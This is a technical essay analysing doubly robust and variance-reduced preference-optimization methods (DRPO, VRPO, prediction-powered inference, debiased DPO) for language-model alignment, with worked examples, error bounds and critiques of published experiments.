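$$p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[g(x,y,y')\big].$$

The direct method fits a preference model $\hat g$, samples responses from the target policy, and averages the predicted probability that they beat the recorded responses $y_{i,1}$ and $y_{i,2}$:

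$$\hat p_{\mathrm{DM}}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac12\sum_{a=1}^2 \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x_i,y,y_{i,a})\big].$$

It requires the preference model to be correct, but it doesn't require a model of the behaviour policy, because the recorded responses were already sampled from the opponent.

Importance sampling uses the judges' choices instead. It gives each winning response the importance weight $\hat w = \pi/\hat\mu$:

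$$\hat p_{\mathrm{IS}}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac12\Big[\hat w(x_i,y_{i,1})\,z_i + \hat w(x_i,y_{i,2})(1-z_i)\Big].$$

This needs no preference model, but it does need the behaviour probabilities, recorded or estimated.

The doubly robust estimator averages the following function over the data:

$$\psi = \frac12\sum_{a=1}^2 \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \frac12\big\{\hat w(x,y_1)-\hat w(x,y_2)\big\}\big\{z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big\}.$$

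The sum is the direct method. The remaining term reweights the difference between each label and the model's prediction, as the one-step estimator does for single rewards.

In the earlier example with one prompt and two responses, the behaviour policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the target policy does the reverse. Suppose judges choose B over A 75% of the time and pick at random between two copies of the same response. The target policy's total preference is $0.64 \times 0.75 + 0.04 \times 0.25 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. A preference model that predicts 50% for every pair gives a direct estimate of 0.50, so the target policy seems no better than the behaviour policy.

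The correction comes from the 32% of pairs that contain one A and one B. Judges choose B in these pairs 25 percentage points more often than the model predicts, and the weights on B and A differ by $4 - 0.25 = 3.75$. The correction is therefore $\tfrac12 \times 0.32 \times 3.75 \times 0.25 = 0.15$, which restores the estimate to 0.65.

| Estimator | Correct behaviour policy (0.8/0.2) | Wrong behaviour policy (0.6/0.4) |
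|---|---|---|
| Direct method, wrong preference model (50%) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Importance sampling | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust, wrong preference model (50%) | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Doubly robust, correct preference model (75%) | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When the behaviour policy is wrong, importance sampling estimates the better policy's win rate at below 50%. The doubly robust estimate is also inaccurate when both models are wrong, but it is still above 50%.

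### Why each pair counts in both orders

The function $\psi$ averages two estimates from each record $(x, y_1, y_2, z)$. The first, which would be doubly robust on its own, treats $y_2$ as the opponent's response and reweights only $y_1$. The second reverses the roles, which is possible because $(x, y_2, y_1, 1-z)$ carries the same information as the original record.

With 1,000 pairs and correct models, using both orders cuts the standard error in the example from 0.026 to 0.015, about as much as tripling the data would. The gain is this large because much of the noise cancels. For instance, when both responses are B, the label is a coin toss, which the one-order estimator multiplies by 4. In $\psi$, the two equal weights cancel and the label drops out. Most of the benefit remains even with the preference model that predicts 50% everywhere, which gives a standard error of 0.016, compared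 with 0.027 for importance sampling.

The compact formula for $\psi$ has a condition that is easy to overlook. It uses a single residual for both orders, which is legitimate only if the preference model's probabilities are complementary, so that $\hat g(x,y_2,y_1) = 1 - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)$. A Bradley-Terry model satisfies this automatically. A language model asked to compare two answers may not, because such judges often favour whichever answer they see first. If the weights are exact, the bias from this source works out as

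$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\hat g(x,y,y')+\hat g(x,y',y)-1\big].$$

A judge whose probabilities for the two orders sum to 1.1 would therefore make every policy look 5 percentage points better than it is, and no amount of data would correct this.

Xu and colleagues remark that setting $\hat g$ to zero turns their estimator into importance sampling, which is true if each order has its own residual. The compact formula needs a complementary model, and a zero model isn't complementary, so the estimate comes out exactly one half too low. A developer can easily fix this by averaging the judge's answers over both orders before using them, or by computing the two residuals separately. The training procedure computes them separately, since it adds every pair to the dataset again in reverse order.

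### How the errors combine

Theorem 2 of the paper gives the estimator's mean squared error:

$$\frac{V}{n} + O\Big(\frac{\|\hat g-g\|}{n}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{\|\hat\mu/\mu-1\|}{n}\Big) + O\Big(\|\hat\mu/\mu-1\|^2\,\|\hat g-g\|^2\Big).$$

Here $V$ is the variance of $\psi$ when both models are correct, so $V/n$ is the semiparametric efficiency bound. The norms are root mean squared errors over the recorded responses, and the one for the behaviour policy measures relative error. The two middle terms are extra variance, which goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows. The product is squared bias, and more comparisons reduce it only if they improve one of the models.

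The theorem assumes coverage, meaning that neither $\pi/\mu$ nor $\pi/\hat\mu$ exceeds some constant $1/\varepsilon$. It also assumes that the developer fitted both models on separate data or used cross-fitting. The estimator is doubly robust because the product of the two models' errors is zero if either model is correct. As with single rewards, it reaches the efficiency bound if both errors go to zero and their product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

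For a complementary preference model the bias has the same form as it does for single rewards. With $\Delta = \hat g - g$ and $\varrho = \mu/\hat\mu$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\{1-\varrho(x,y)\}\,\Delta(x,y,y')\big].$$

In the example, this gives a bias of −0.08, the gap between 0.57 and 0.65. A preference model that reversed the judges' preference, predicting that B wins only 25% of the time, would double the bias and lower the estimate to 0.48, so the developer would reject the better policy.

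Only the target policy's response needs a weight in this formula, because the opponent is whichever policy produced the data. This simplifies the formula, but it means the target policy is compared with the model that produced the dataset, however weak that model is. If two different models wrote the responses in each pair, as with the Qwen3 pairs in the Instella dataset, the assumption of independent draws from one policy fails, and the formulas need separate weights for each source.

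### From scoring a policy to training one

For training, DRPO looks for the policy in a class $\Pi$ that maximises

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

An estimator that is accurate for one fixed policy may still be a poor training objective, because an optimiser seeks out policies whose scores happen to be too high. Xu and colleagues therefore bound the largest estimation error over the whole class. The trained policy has the best estimated score, so its true total preference can fall short of the best in the class by at most twice that error, plus an allowance for the penalty. Their Theorem 5 bounds the shortfall by

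$$O\Big(\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + v/n + \|\hat\mu/\mu-1\|\,\|\hat g-g\|\Big),$$

where $v$ measures how flexible the policy class is. The theorem assumes that $v$ is finite and that coverage holds for every policy in the class, including those the optimiser tries and discards. It does not assume the Bradley-Terry model.

The bound depends on the penalty weight $\beta$ however large the dataset is. The trained policy is therefore doubly robust in the sense that its shortfall disappears if one model is correct and $\beta$ also goes to zero as the data grow. In practice, developers fix $\beta$, and Xu and colleagues used 0.04.

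At a fixed $\beta$, the reference policy directly affects the result, because the optimal policy is proportional to $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$, where $q$ is the response's average probability of beating the opponent. DRPO uses the same estimate of the reference policy in the weights and in the penalty, but a correct preference model protects only against errors in the weights. In the example, the wrong estimate (0.6/0.4) overstates the odds of B against A by a factor of 8/3. The optimal policy's odds are then too high by the same factor, even if the preference model is perfect and the data are unlimited. With $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal policy's share of B rises from 40% to 64%. With $\beta = 0.04$, the share is above 99% either way, so the error hardly matters.

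A developer can avoid this by using a model they choose in the penalty. They then need the estimate of the behaviour policy only for the weights, where double robustness applies.

### When win rate and reward part ways

Under the Bradley-Terry model, maximising total preference also maximises expected reward if the policy is unrestricted. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) generalises this by showing that maximising any strictly increasing transformation of the win probability gives the same best policy, which also has the highest win rate against every opponent.

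A fixed penalty breaks the equivalence because the optimiser then trades each improvement against divergence from the reference, and the two objectives weight improvements differently. Suppose the opponent's responses all have reward 0. Raising the policy's reward from 0 to 2 lifts its win probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 2 to 6 adds only another 0.12. The second step therefore counts twice as much as the first under the reward objective, but less than a third as much under total preference. Changing $\beta$ rescales both steps together, so no choice of $\beta$ makes the objectives agree.

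*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, but maximizing average reward and maximizing the probability of being preferred, both legitimate objectives, lead to different policies. Three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and a heavy penalty keeps the first two in a ratio of about two to one. A mixture of those two has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third, but the third response is preferred to the mixture 50.5% of the time.

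Total preference may have a practical advantage as a target when the reward model is unreliable. Once a response is almost certain to win, raising its predicted reward further adds almost nothing to its score, so training does little to push the policy toward text with absurdly high predicted rewards. The effect comes from the choice of target and would remain without the doubly robust correction.

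### The comparison with PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues also compare the methods on expected reward, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Their Theorem 7 bounds how far each method falls short of the best possible expected reward. Leaving out constants and the smaller term $v/n$, the bounds are:

| Method | Bound on the loss in expected reward |
|---|---|
| PPO | $\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + \lVert\hat r-r\rVert$ |
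| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta} + \tfrac1\beta\sqrt{v/n} + \lVert\hat\mu/\mu-1\rVert$ |
| DRPO | $\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + \lVert\hat\mu/\mu-1\rVert\,\lVert\hat r-r\rVert$ |

In DPO's bound, $c$ is the smallest reward gap between the best response and the runner-up. The bounds for PPO and DPO each contain a first-stage error at first order, while DRPO's contains only the product of two first-stage errors. If both errors shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, then with 10,000 comparisons the last term is about 0.1 for PPO and DPO and 0.01 for DRPO.

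PPO's objective is a plug-in estimate, so errors in the reward model carry over into the objective. In DPO, the policy that represents the true reward depends on the reference policy. If the reference is wrong, the policy class may not contain the policy needed to represent that reward.

These are upper bounds, however, so a smaller bound for one method doesn't prove that it loses less. The two-response example shows how loose DPO's bound can be. If judges choose B over A 75% of the time, the reward gap is log 3. Using the wrong reference (0.6/0.4) makes the relative error $\|\hat\mu/\mu-1\|$ equal to 0.5, but a DPO policy that can take any probabilities still recovers the reward gap exactly. With $\beta=0.1$, it favours B over A by odds of $(0.4/0.6)\times 3^{10}$, or about 39,000 to 1, so it loses almost nothing. Similarly, PPO with a very small penalty finds the best response as long as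 the reward model ranks it first, however large the reward errors are.

Xu and colleagues argue that their bounds are tight. The terms for sample size match known lower bounds for PPO and DPO. In some settings, such as a linear reward with normally distributed prompts, PPO's loss is proportional to the reward model's error. They also describe a lasting loss for DPO when the reference stays wrong. These results show that the first-order terms can't be dropped in general, but not that they are large for a particular language model.

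The coverage constant $\varepsilon$ also affects the two methods' bounds differently. In the appendix, DRPO's product of reward and behaviour-policy errors is divided by $\varepsilon$, while PPO's reward error is divided only by $\sqrt\varepsilon$. On these terms alone, DRPO's bound is lower only if the relative error in the behaviour policy is below roughly $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about 10% with weights of up to 100.

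Some of the assumptions are also much stronger than they look:

- Coverage must hold for every policy in the class, and the class must contain the policy that always gives the best response. Together these require the behaviour policy to produce the best response to every prompt with probability at least $\varepsilon$.
- For DPO, the proof needs every possible response to have probability at least $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy. There can then be at most $1/\varepsilon$ possible responses, which for free text makes the constant astronomical.
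- Converting a loss in total preference into a loss in reward requires bounded rewards. If reward differences can reach 6, the slope of the logistic curve can be as low as 0.0025, so a loss of 0.01 in total preference could correspond to a loss of 4 in reward.

### What the training code computes

The doubly robust score contains an average over the target policy's responses, and the target policy changes at every training step. DRPO therefore samples new responses throughout training, as PPO does, and gives up one of DPO's main savings. Each update has the following steps:

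1. Sample two or three responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Use the preference model to predict how likely each is to beat the recorded responses, and raise the probability of each sampled response in proportion to that prediction.
3. For each recorded pair, compute the difference between the judge's choice and the model's prediction, multiply it by the importance weight, and adjust the probability of the recorded response accordingly.
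4. Penalise departures from the reference policy.

Like DPO, the pairwise correction pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, but the size of the push depends on how badly the preference model predicted the choice. If the model gave the judge's choice a probability of 1, the pair has no effect through this term.

Xu and colleagues clip the importance weights to between 0.04 and 2.5 to keep them from destabilising training, though this introduces some bias. In the example, clipping would reduce the weight on B from 4 to 2.5 and make the estimate 0.59 instead of 0.65, even with the correct behaviour policy. The code also treats the clipped weight as a constant when computing gradients, so a pair with an extreme weight still has a limited influence on the policy.

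The penalty in the code also differs slightly from the one in the theory. For each sampled response the code computes $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, where $\rho = \hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. The average of this is the intended KL divergence from $\pi$ to the reference. But the code differentiates it while holding the samples fixed, which on average gives the gradient of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The two are nearly equal when the policies are close but can differ a lot when they are not. The theorems therefore describe a somewhat different procedure from the one used in the experiments.

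### Testing the estimator on film reviews

The most direct test of double robustness uses IMDb film reviews and synthetic preferences, so the true answer is known. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, to continue reviews from their first five words. A sentiment classifier scored pairs of continuations, and they drew labels from a Bradley-Terry model with those scores as rewards, so the more positive continuation tended to be preferred. They then trained a new policy on the labels with DPO. They generated responses to 25,000 test prompts from both models and found that the new policy's total preference over the fine-tuned GPT-Neo was 0.681.

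They estimated this number from much smaller samples, with each first-stage model either right or wrong, and repeated this 500 times. The right preference model was the classifier that had generated the labels, and the wrong one returned a random number between 0 and 1. The right behaviour policy was the fine-tuned model, and the wrong one was the original GPT-Neo before fine-tuning.

The results matched the theory. When both models were wrong, the error was much larger than when either was right, and it barely fell beyond 800 pairs. When both were right, the error was close to zero by 1,500 pairs.

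Random noise is a mild misspecification, though. It averages to 50% for every pair and is complementary on average, so it acts like the uninformative preference model in the example with extra variance. A real preference model is more likely to be wrong systematically, for instance by favouring long answers, and its errors may be largest on the responses for which the weights are also wrong. The test also used exact models as the "right" ones, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer has to estimate both and gets each roughly right.

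A repetition with Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model, is less reassuring. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors that Xu and colleagues report gives typical errors on the same scale as total preference itself:

| Models | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
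| Wrong behaviour policy | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

The error keeps falling, as it should, when the behaviour policy is wrong, but it levels off at about 0.13 when the preference model is wrong, although double robustness implies that it should go to zero. The most likely cause is clipping, because Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 in this test, and a capped weight is no longer correct. The remaining error is large. The paper gives only one true value, 0.681. If that value also holds for the larger model, guessing 0.5 would be off by 0.18, so the correction removes only about a third of that error.

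### Testing the trained policies

Xu and colleagues trained on two standard datasets: summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). The starting models had 1 billion parameters for TL;DR and 1.5 billion for HH. They tried DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model and with a more general one that allows cyclic preferences, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results.

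On TL;DR, both versions clearly beat PPO and DPO. On HH, the version with the general preference model did best. The Bradley-Terry version won 57% of comparisons with PPO and roughly tied with DPO. The rankings were similar at lower sampling temperatures, which make a model's output less random.

Xu and colleagues attribute the TL;DR result partly to the reference policy, which was trained on a different dataset and so probably misrepresents how the recorded summaries were generated. This is plausible, but the experiment compares whole algorithms, which differ in other ways. DRPO also learns from fresh samples, which DPO does not, and it maximises a win probability instead of a reward, which could explain its advantage over PPO. In their PPO runs on HH, an overconfident reward model led the policy to repeat high-reward tokens. A win probability levels off as it approaches one, so maximising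 it would discourage this repetition even without the correction. Training once with the preference model alone and once with the correction added would separate these explanations.

For TL;DR, GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries under instructions to prefer the shorter one as long as it was clear and kept the main idea. This favors a method that happens to produce short summaries.

In their conference slides, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, Xu, Ye and colleagues compare DRPO with seven more methods on TL;DR. DRPO beat all seven, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO, which has the same population objective as DRPO. All seven win rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 comparisons each. If so, the margin of error on the 57.5% is about 7 percentage points, and the win over ORPO is only just distinguishable from a tie.

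The slides also give results for the HH models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. Xu and colleagues replaced its usual GPT-4 Turbo reference answers, which all the small models lost to, with answers from the supervised model they had started from. The scores for the five best methods are:

| Method | Win rate adjusted for length (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 92.2 | 90.9 |
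| rDPO | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| DRPO | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| cDPO | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 84.1 |

Dr. DPO is a distributionally robust version of DPO, designed for noisy preference data, and is not doubly robust despite its name. It beat DRPO by about 6 points on AlpacaEval, where DRPO came third of nine methods. DRPO's raw lead over ordinary DPO was less than one point, and with only 805 prompts, sampling error alone is a little over one point per score. On TL;DR, however, DRPO won 72.5% of comparisons with Dr. DPO. DRPO is competitive in these tests, but the claim that it is generally superior to other robust methods doesn't hold outside the tasks it was trained on.

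### Replications and successors

No one outside the original group appears to have published a replication of DRPO's training results. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey presents the method favourably, but Chengchun Shi co-wrote both the survey and the DRPO paper. The method also has not been tested on larger models, which Xu and colleagues say they lacked the hardware for.

Newer work has developed the estimator further. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a similar correction for comparing finished models. The closest successor in training is *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026), which keeps total preference as the target but no longer assumes that the policy behind the human-labelled data is also the opponent. An AI judge first compares fresh responses from the target and reference policies. The method then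 corrects for the judge's bias using how often people and the judge disagree on the human-labelled pairs.

In each human-labelled pair, one response now needs a weight to make it represent the target policy, and the other needs a weight to make it represent the reference policy. The two weights multiply, so a pair with a weight of 4 on each response counts 16 times. The target then no longer depends on how the dataset was collected, but the estimate depends even more on a few unusual pairs. Xia and colleagues prove that their estimator reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, but they state that this holds for evaluating a policy fixed in advance, not for learning one. DRPO's efficiency result has the same limit.

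## Can predicted preference labels cut variance without adding bias?

An AI judge can label far more response pairs than people can for the same money. But its labels differ from people's, so a model trained on them learns to match the judge's labels rather than human preferences. Several recent methods therefore average the judge's labels over a large set of pairs, then correct that average using the judge's errors on a smaller set that people have also labelled.

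This is the one-step estimator again, with the judge in place of the reward model. The propensity is now the probability that a pair receives a human label. If the developer picks pairs for human labelling at random, they know this probability exactly, so one of the two nuisance models is correct by design. A bad judge then can't bias the estimate, though it can make it noisier.

### What a judge's labels are worth

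*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops the correction for means, quantiles and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid no matter which model makes the predictions.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's responses to the old policy's. A judge has labelled $N = 20{,}000$ pairs. People have labelled another $n = 200$, and the judge has labelled those as well. Let $z$ be 1 if the person chose the new policy's response, and let $f$ be the judge's label for the same pair. In the form that *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, gives for a simple average, the estimated win rate is

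$$\hat p = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - f_i).$$

In the 200 shared pairs, the judge chooses the new policy 121 times and people choose it 103 times, so the judge overestimates its win rate by 9 percentage points. If the judge chooses the new policy in 60% of the 20,000 pairs, the corrected estimate is 51%, a much smaller lead than the judge's labels alone indicate.

The variance of this estimate is $\mathrm{Var}(f)/N + \mathrm{Var}(z-f)/n$. For a win rate near 50%, a human label has a variance of 0.25. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and errs equally often in each direction, $z-f$ is 1 or −1 in a fifth of pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.2. The total is $0.25/20{,}000 + 0.2/200 \approx 0.00101$, the same variance as 247 human labels alone, so the 20,000 judge labels are equivalent to 47 extra human labels. With 95% agreement, the estimate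 would be as precise as one from about 950 human labels.

At 75% agreement the judge adds nothing, and below that the correction introduces more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this with a tuning parameter $\lambda$ that moves between ignoring the predictions and using them fully:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i + \lambda\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N f_j - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i\Big).$$

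The bracketed term averages to zero, so any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased. With balanced errors and a win rate near 50%, the best $\lambda$ is close to twice the agreement rate minus one, or about 0.6 for a judge with 80% agreement.

| Agreement with people | Equivalent human labels, $\lambda = 1$ | Equivalent human labels, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 134 | 214 |
| 75% | 198 | 266 |
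| 80% | 247 | 311 |
| 95% | 952 | 1,010 |

More judge labels would hardly help, because the remaining error comes almost entirely from the 200 human labels. Even an unlimited supply of judge labels would only raise 311 to 312.

Errors that consistently favour one policy do less harm than erratic ones. If all the errors of the judge with 80% agreement favoured the new policy, its labels would raise the total to about 308 at $\lambda = 1$ instead of 247. The effect of these errors is the same in both sets of pairs, so the correction subtracts it. The corrected estimate still converges to what the human labellers would choose, including any mistakes they make.

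Like any first-stage model, the judge must not have been trained on the 200 human labels used for the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a developer who has only one small labelled set for both training and correction. They found that their method, cross-prediction, consistently gave more statistical power than setting aside part of the labels for training.

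### From an average to a training loss

A training loss is also an average over pairs, so the same correction applies to it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction in variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). VRPO keeps the usual reward-based loss, whereas DRPO maximises total preference.

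VRPO involves two models of people's choices. The primary model is the one the developer wants, either a reward model or a DPO policy, with parameters $\theta$. The auxiliary model $\hat g$ is a more flexible preference model that the developer trains beforehand and uses only to predict labels. Write $\ell(x,y_1,y_2,z;\theta)$ for the primary model's loss on a labelled pair, and $\hat\ell(x,y_1,y_2;\theta)$ for its average loss when the label is drawn from $\hat g$. VRPO minimises

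$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(x_i,y_{i,1},y_{i,2},z_i;\theta) \;-\; \hat\ell(x_i,y_{i,1},y_{i,2};\theta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\hat\mu(\cdot\mid x_i)}\,\hat\ell(x_i,y,y';\theta)\Big].$$

Ordinary training would minimise $\ell$ alone. The two $\hat\ell$ terms use predicted labels, one on the recorded pairs and the other on fresh pairs sampled for the same prompts. If the developer knows the behaviour policy and samples the fresh pairs from it, both sets of pairs have the same distribution. The two terms then cancel on average for every $\theta$, however poor the auxiliary model is. In a finite sample they differ slightly, and the difference corrects for chance variation in the recorded pairs.

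For example, suppose the primary model scores responses only by length, and one response in every pair is longer by the same amount. In half the pairs the extra text is useful, and people choose the longer response 90% of the time. In the other half it is padding, and they choose the longer response 60% of the time. The primary model has to predict the same probability for every pair, and its best fit is the average, 75%.

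With 1,000 comparisons, ordinary training estimates this 75% with a standard error of 1.37 points. Part of that error comes from the mix of pairs in the sample. If 520 pairs happen to contain useful detail, the longer response is expected to win 75.6% of the time. An auxiliary model that has learned the 90% and 60% figures predicts 75.6% on the recorded pairs and 75% on fresh ones, so VRPO subtracts the 0.6-point difference from the estimate. This lowers the standard error to 1.28 points, as if the developer had collected 136 more comparisons, but doesn't remove the randomness in people's individual choices.

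A bad auxiliary model would not bias this estimate, but it could make the estimate less precise. If the model predicted the reverse of people's preferences, the standard error would rise to 1.60 points. VRPO has no equivalent of $\lambda$ to limit this increase.

### What VRPO estimates when the primary model is wrong

The gain in the length example exists only because the primary model is wrong. If people chose the longer response 75% of the time in both kinds of pair, a correct auxiliary model would predict 75% everywhere. Its predictions for recorded and fresh pairs would always match, so there would be nothing to correct. Ye and colleagues prove more generally that, in large samples, the variance reduction depends on how much the expected gradient of the loss varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. When the primary model is correct, that gradient is zero for every pair at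 the true parameters, so the variance reduction is also zero.

When the primary model is wrong, VRPO gives a more precise estimate of the same compromise that ordinary training would reach with unlimited data. In the example, that compromise is 75%, which is wrong for both kinds of pair. Even if the auxiliary model predicts the correct figures, VRPO uses its predictions only to reduce noise. Ye and colleagues' bound on the policy's loss of reward therefore has the same misspecification term for VRPO and ordinary training.

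Ye and colleagues' proof that lower variance means higher reward also assumes that the parameters with the lowest expected loss earn the highest reward in the class, which they acknowledge is restrictive. Gopalan and colleagues' example with three responses violates this assumption, because the best DPO fit earns less than the starting policy. Without the assumption, Ye and colleagues show only that VRPO has a lower upper bound on the loss of reward.

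Double robustness requires a correct primary model for a related reason. Suppose the auxiliary model is perfect but the developer samples fresh pairs from the wrong policy, so that 80% of them contain useful detail instead of 50%. The human-label loss and the predicted loss on the recorded pairs cancel on average. This leaves only the loss on fresh pairs, which is minimized at $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 84\%$ instead of 75%. With a correct primary model, the same parameters would fit every pair best, so the share of pairs with useful detail would not matter. VRPO is therefore doubly robust in the setting where it offers no asymptotic gain in precision.

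### How VRPO performed

Ye and colleagues tested double robustness on IMDb film reviews with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and simulated Bradley-Terry preferences. For the wrong auxiliary model, they reversed every preference probability, which is a harsher test than the random noise in the DRPO experiment. For the wrong reference policy, they used the base model before fine-tuning. The average reward was around 0.95 out of 1 at most sampling temperatures when both models were right, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was wrong, and below 0.8 when both were wrong. This order matches the theory, although they measured the trained policy's reward and not whether its parameters converged.

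VRPO also beat DPO on this task when its auxiliary model came from DPO's estimated reward. The simulated preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, so in theory VRPO should have no large-sample gain over DPO unless the reward is misspecified. Ye and colleagues think it was misspecified, because the choice probabilities implied by the DPO policy differed substantially from the true ones.

The experiments on the HH dialogues compared VRPO with DPO and seven other preference-training methods at five sampling temperatures. VRPO's win rate ranged from 53% against Dr. DPO to 98% against ORPO, and was 78–81% against ordinary DPO. VRPO used a hinge loss in these experiments instead of DPO's logistic loss, so the fairest comparison is with DPO using the same hinge loss, which VRPO beat 81–84% of the time.

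These margins are much larger than a modest reduction in variance would suggest, and they have at least two other possible explanations. One is the auxiliary model, which Ye and colleagues trained on the same comparisons as the primary model. If it had memorised the labels, the losses on the recorded pairs would cancel, and VRPO would train only on fresh responses labelled by the auxiliary model. That might work well, but the human labels would no longer correct the auxiliary model's errors. Training with only the auxiliary model's labels would show how much the human-label terms contribute.

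The other explanation is the evaluator, GPT-4o-mini. Ye and colleagues had noticed that it favoured detail, even irrelevant detail, so they told it to prefer shorter summaries, but they gave no such instruction for dialogue. In one of their examples, VRPO's answer wrongly states that "meta" is the Greek word for metamorphosis, and the evaluator preferred that answer for its explanatory context.

The results on AlpacaEval 2.0 support the same conclusion. VRPO won 93.79% of comparisons with the supervised model, and Dr. DPO won 90.93%. Adjusting for length shrinks VRPO's lead from 2.9 percentage points to 0.8, which is within sampling error.

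The gains over DPO were smaller on TL;DR. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reference policy and the source of the recorded summaries, which is plausible because the predicted losses no longer cancel exactly. But TL;DR is also the task where the evaluator had instructions to ignore needless detail. That could also explain the smaller gains, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

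They also trained reward models with and without the correction and optimised a policy against each. With PPO, the corrected reward model led to win rates of 58–64% at four temperatures and 48% when sampling was deterministic. With GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, the win rates were 52%, 59% and 77% at the three temperatures tested. These gains are smaller than those on HH with the one-stage method.

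### Correcting an AI judge during training

VRPO learns its label predictor from human comparisons, while other methods start with an existing AI judge. One such method, Debiased DPO (DB-DPO), from Xia and colleagues, computes the DPO loss on AI-labelled pairs. It then adds the difference between the loss with the human label and the loss with the judge's label, computed on the human-labelled pairs. Importance weights adjust for any difference in how the two sets of responses were produced.

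Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO with judges deliberately biased towards the first response listed, longer summaries, or text to which the judge model assigned high probability. A fifth of the pairs had target labels, which came from a sentiment classifier for the film-review task and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks, not from people. The judges agreed with the target labels 63–67% of the time. The table gives win rates as judged by the model that supplied the target labels.

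| Task | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. DB-DPO also scored higher than mixed labels when judged by a GPT model that had no part in training, but on dialogue the difference (55.4% against 53.8%) was within the margin of error. The importance weights contributed little, since setting them all to one lowered the win rate on summaries by only 0.6 points.

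Xia and colleagues' other method, DIPO, which corrects total preference, gained more from an extra term that uses only the target labels. Adding the term raised DIPO's win rate on summaries from 69.8% to 75.8%. They point out that the term also effectively halves the KL penalty, so the improvement may come partly from weaker regularisation.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, apply the correction to image generators and show that it amounts to changing the labels. A pair that only the judge has seen keeps the judge's probability $f$ as its target. A pair with a human label $z$ gets the target

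$$f + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(z - f).$$

If people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. Suppose the judge gives the left image a 70% chance of winning. The target is then $0.7 + 4 \times 0.3 = 1.9$ if the person chooses that image and −2.1 if the person rejects it.

Neither number is a possible probability, and this can cause a problem in training. In ordinary DPO, the gradient for a pair fades as the policy comes to favour the chosen response. With a target of 1.9, the gradient's size never falls below 0.9, so the loss has no minimum, and a network flexible enough to fit that pair separately could lower its loss without limit. Unbiasedness for any fixed policy doesn't prevent this, because training searches for the policy with the lowest loss. Pham and colleagues use a multiplier of 2 in practice, because each training batch contains equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled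 pairs, but this still gives targets of 1.3 and −0.7. VRPO's correction has the same property with a logistic loss. Ye and colleagues say they chose the hinge loss for HH partly to prevent exploding gradients.

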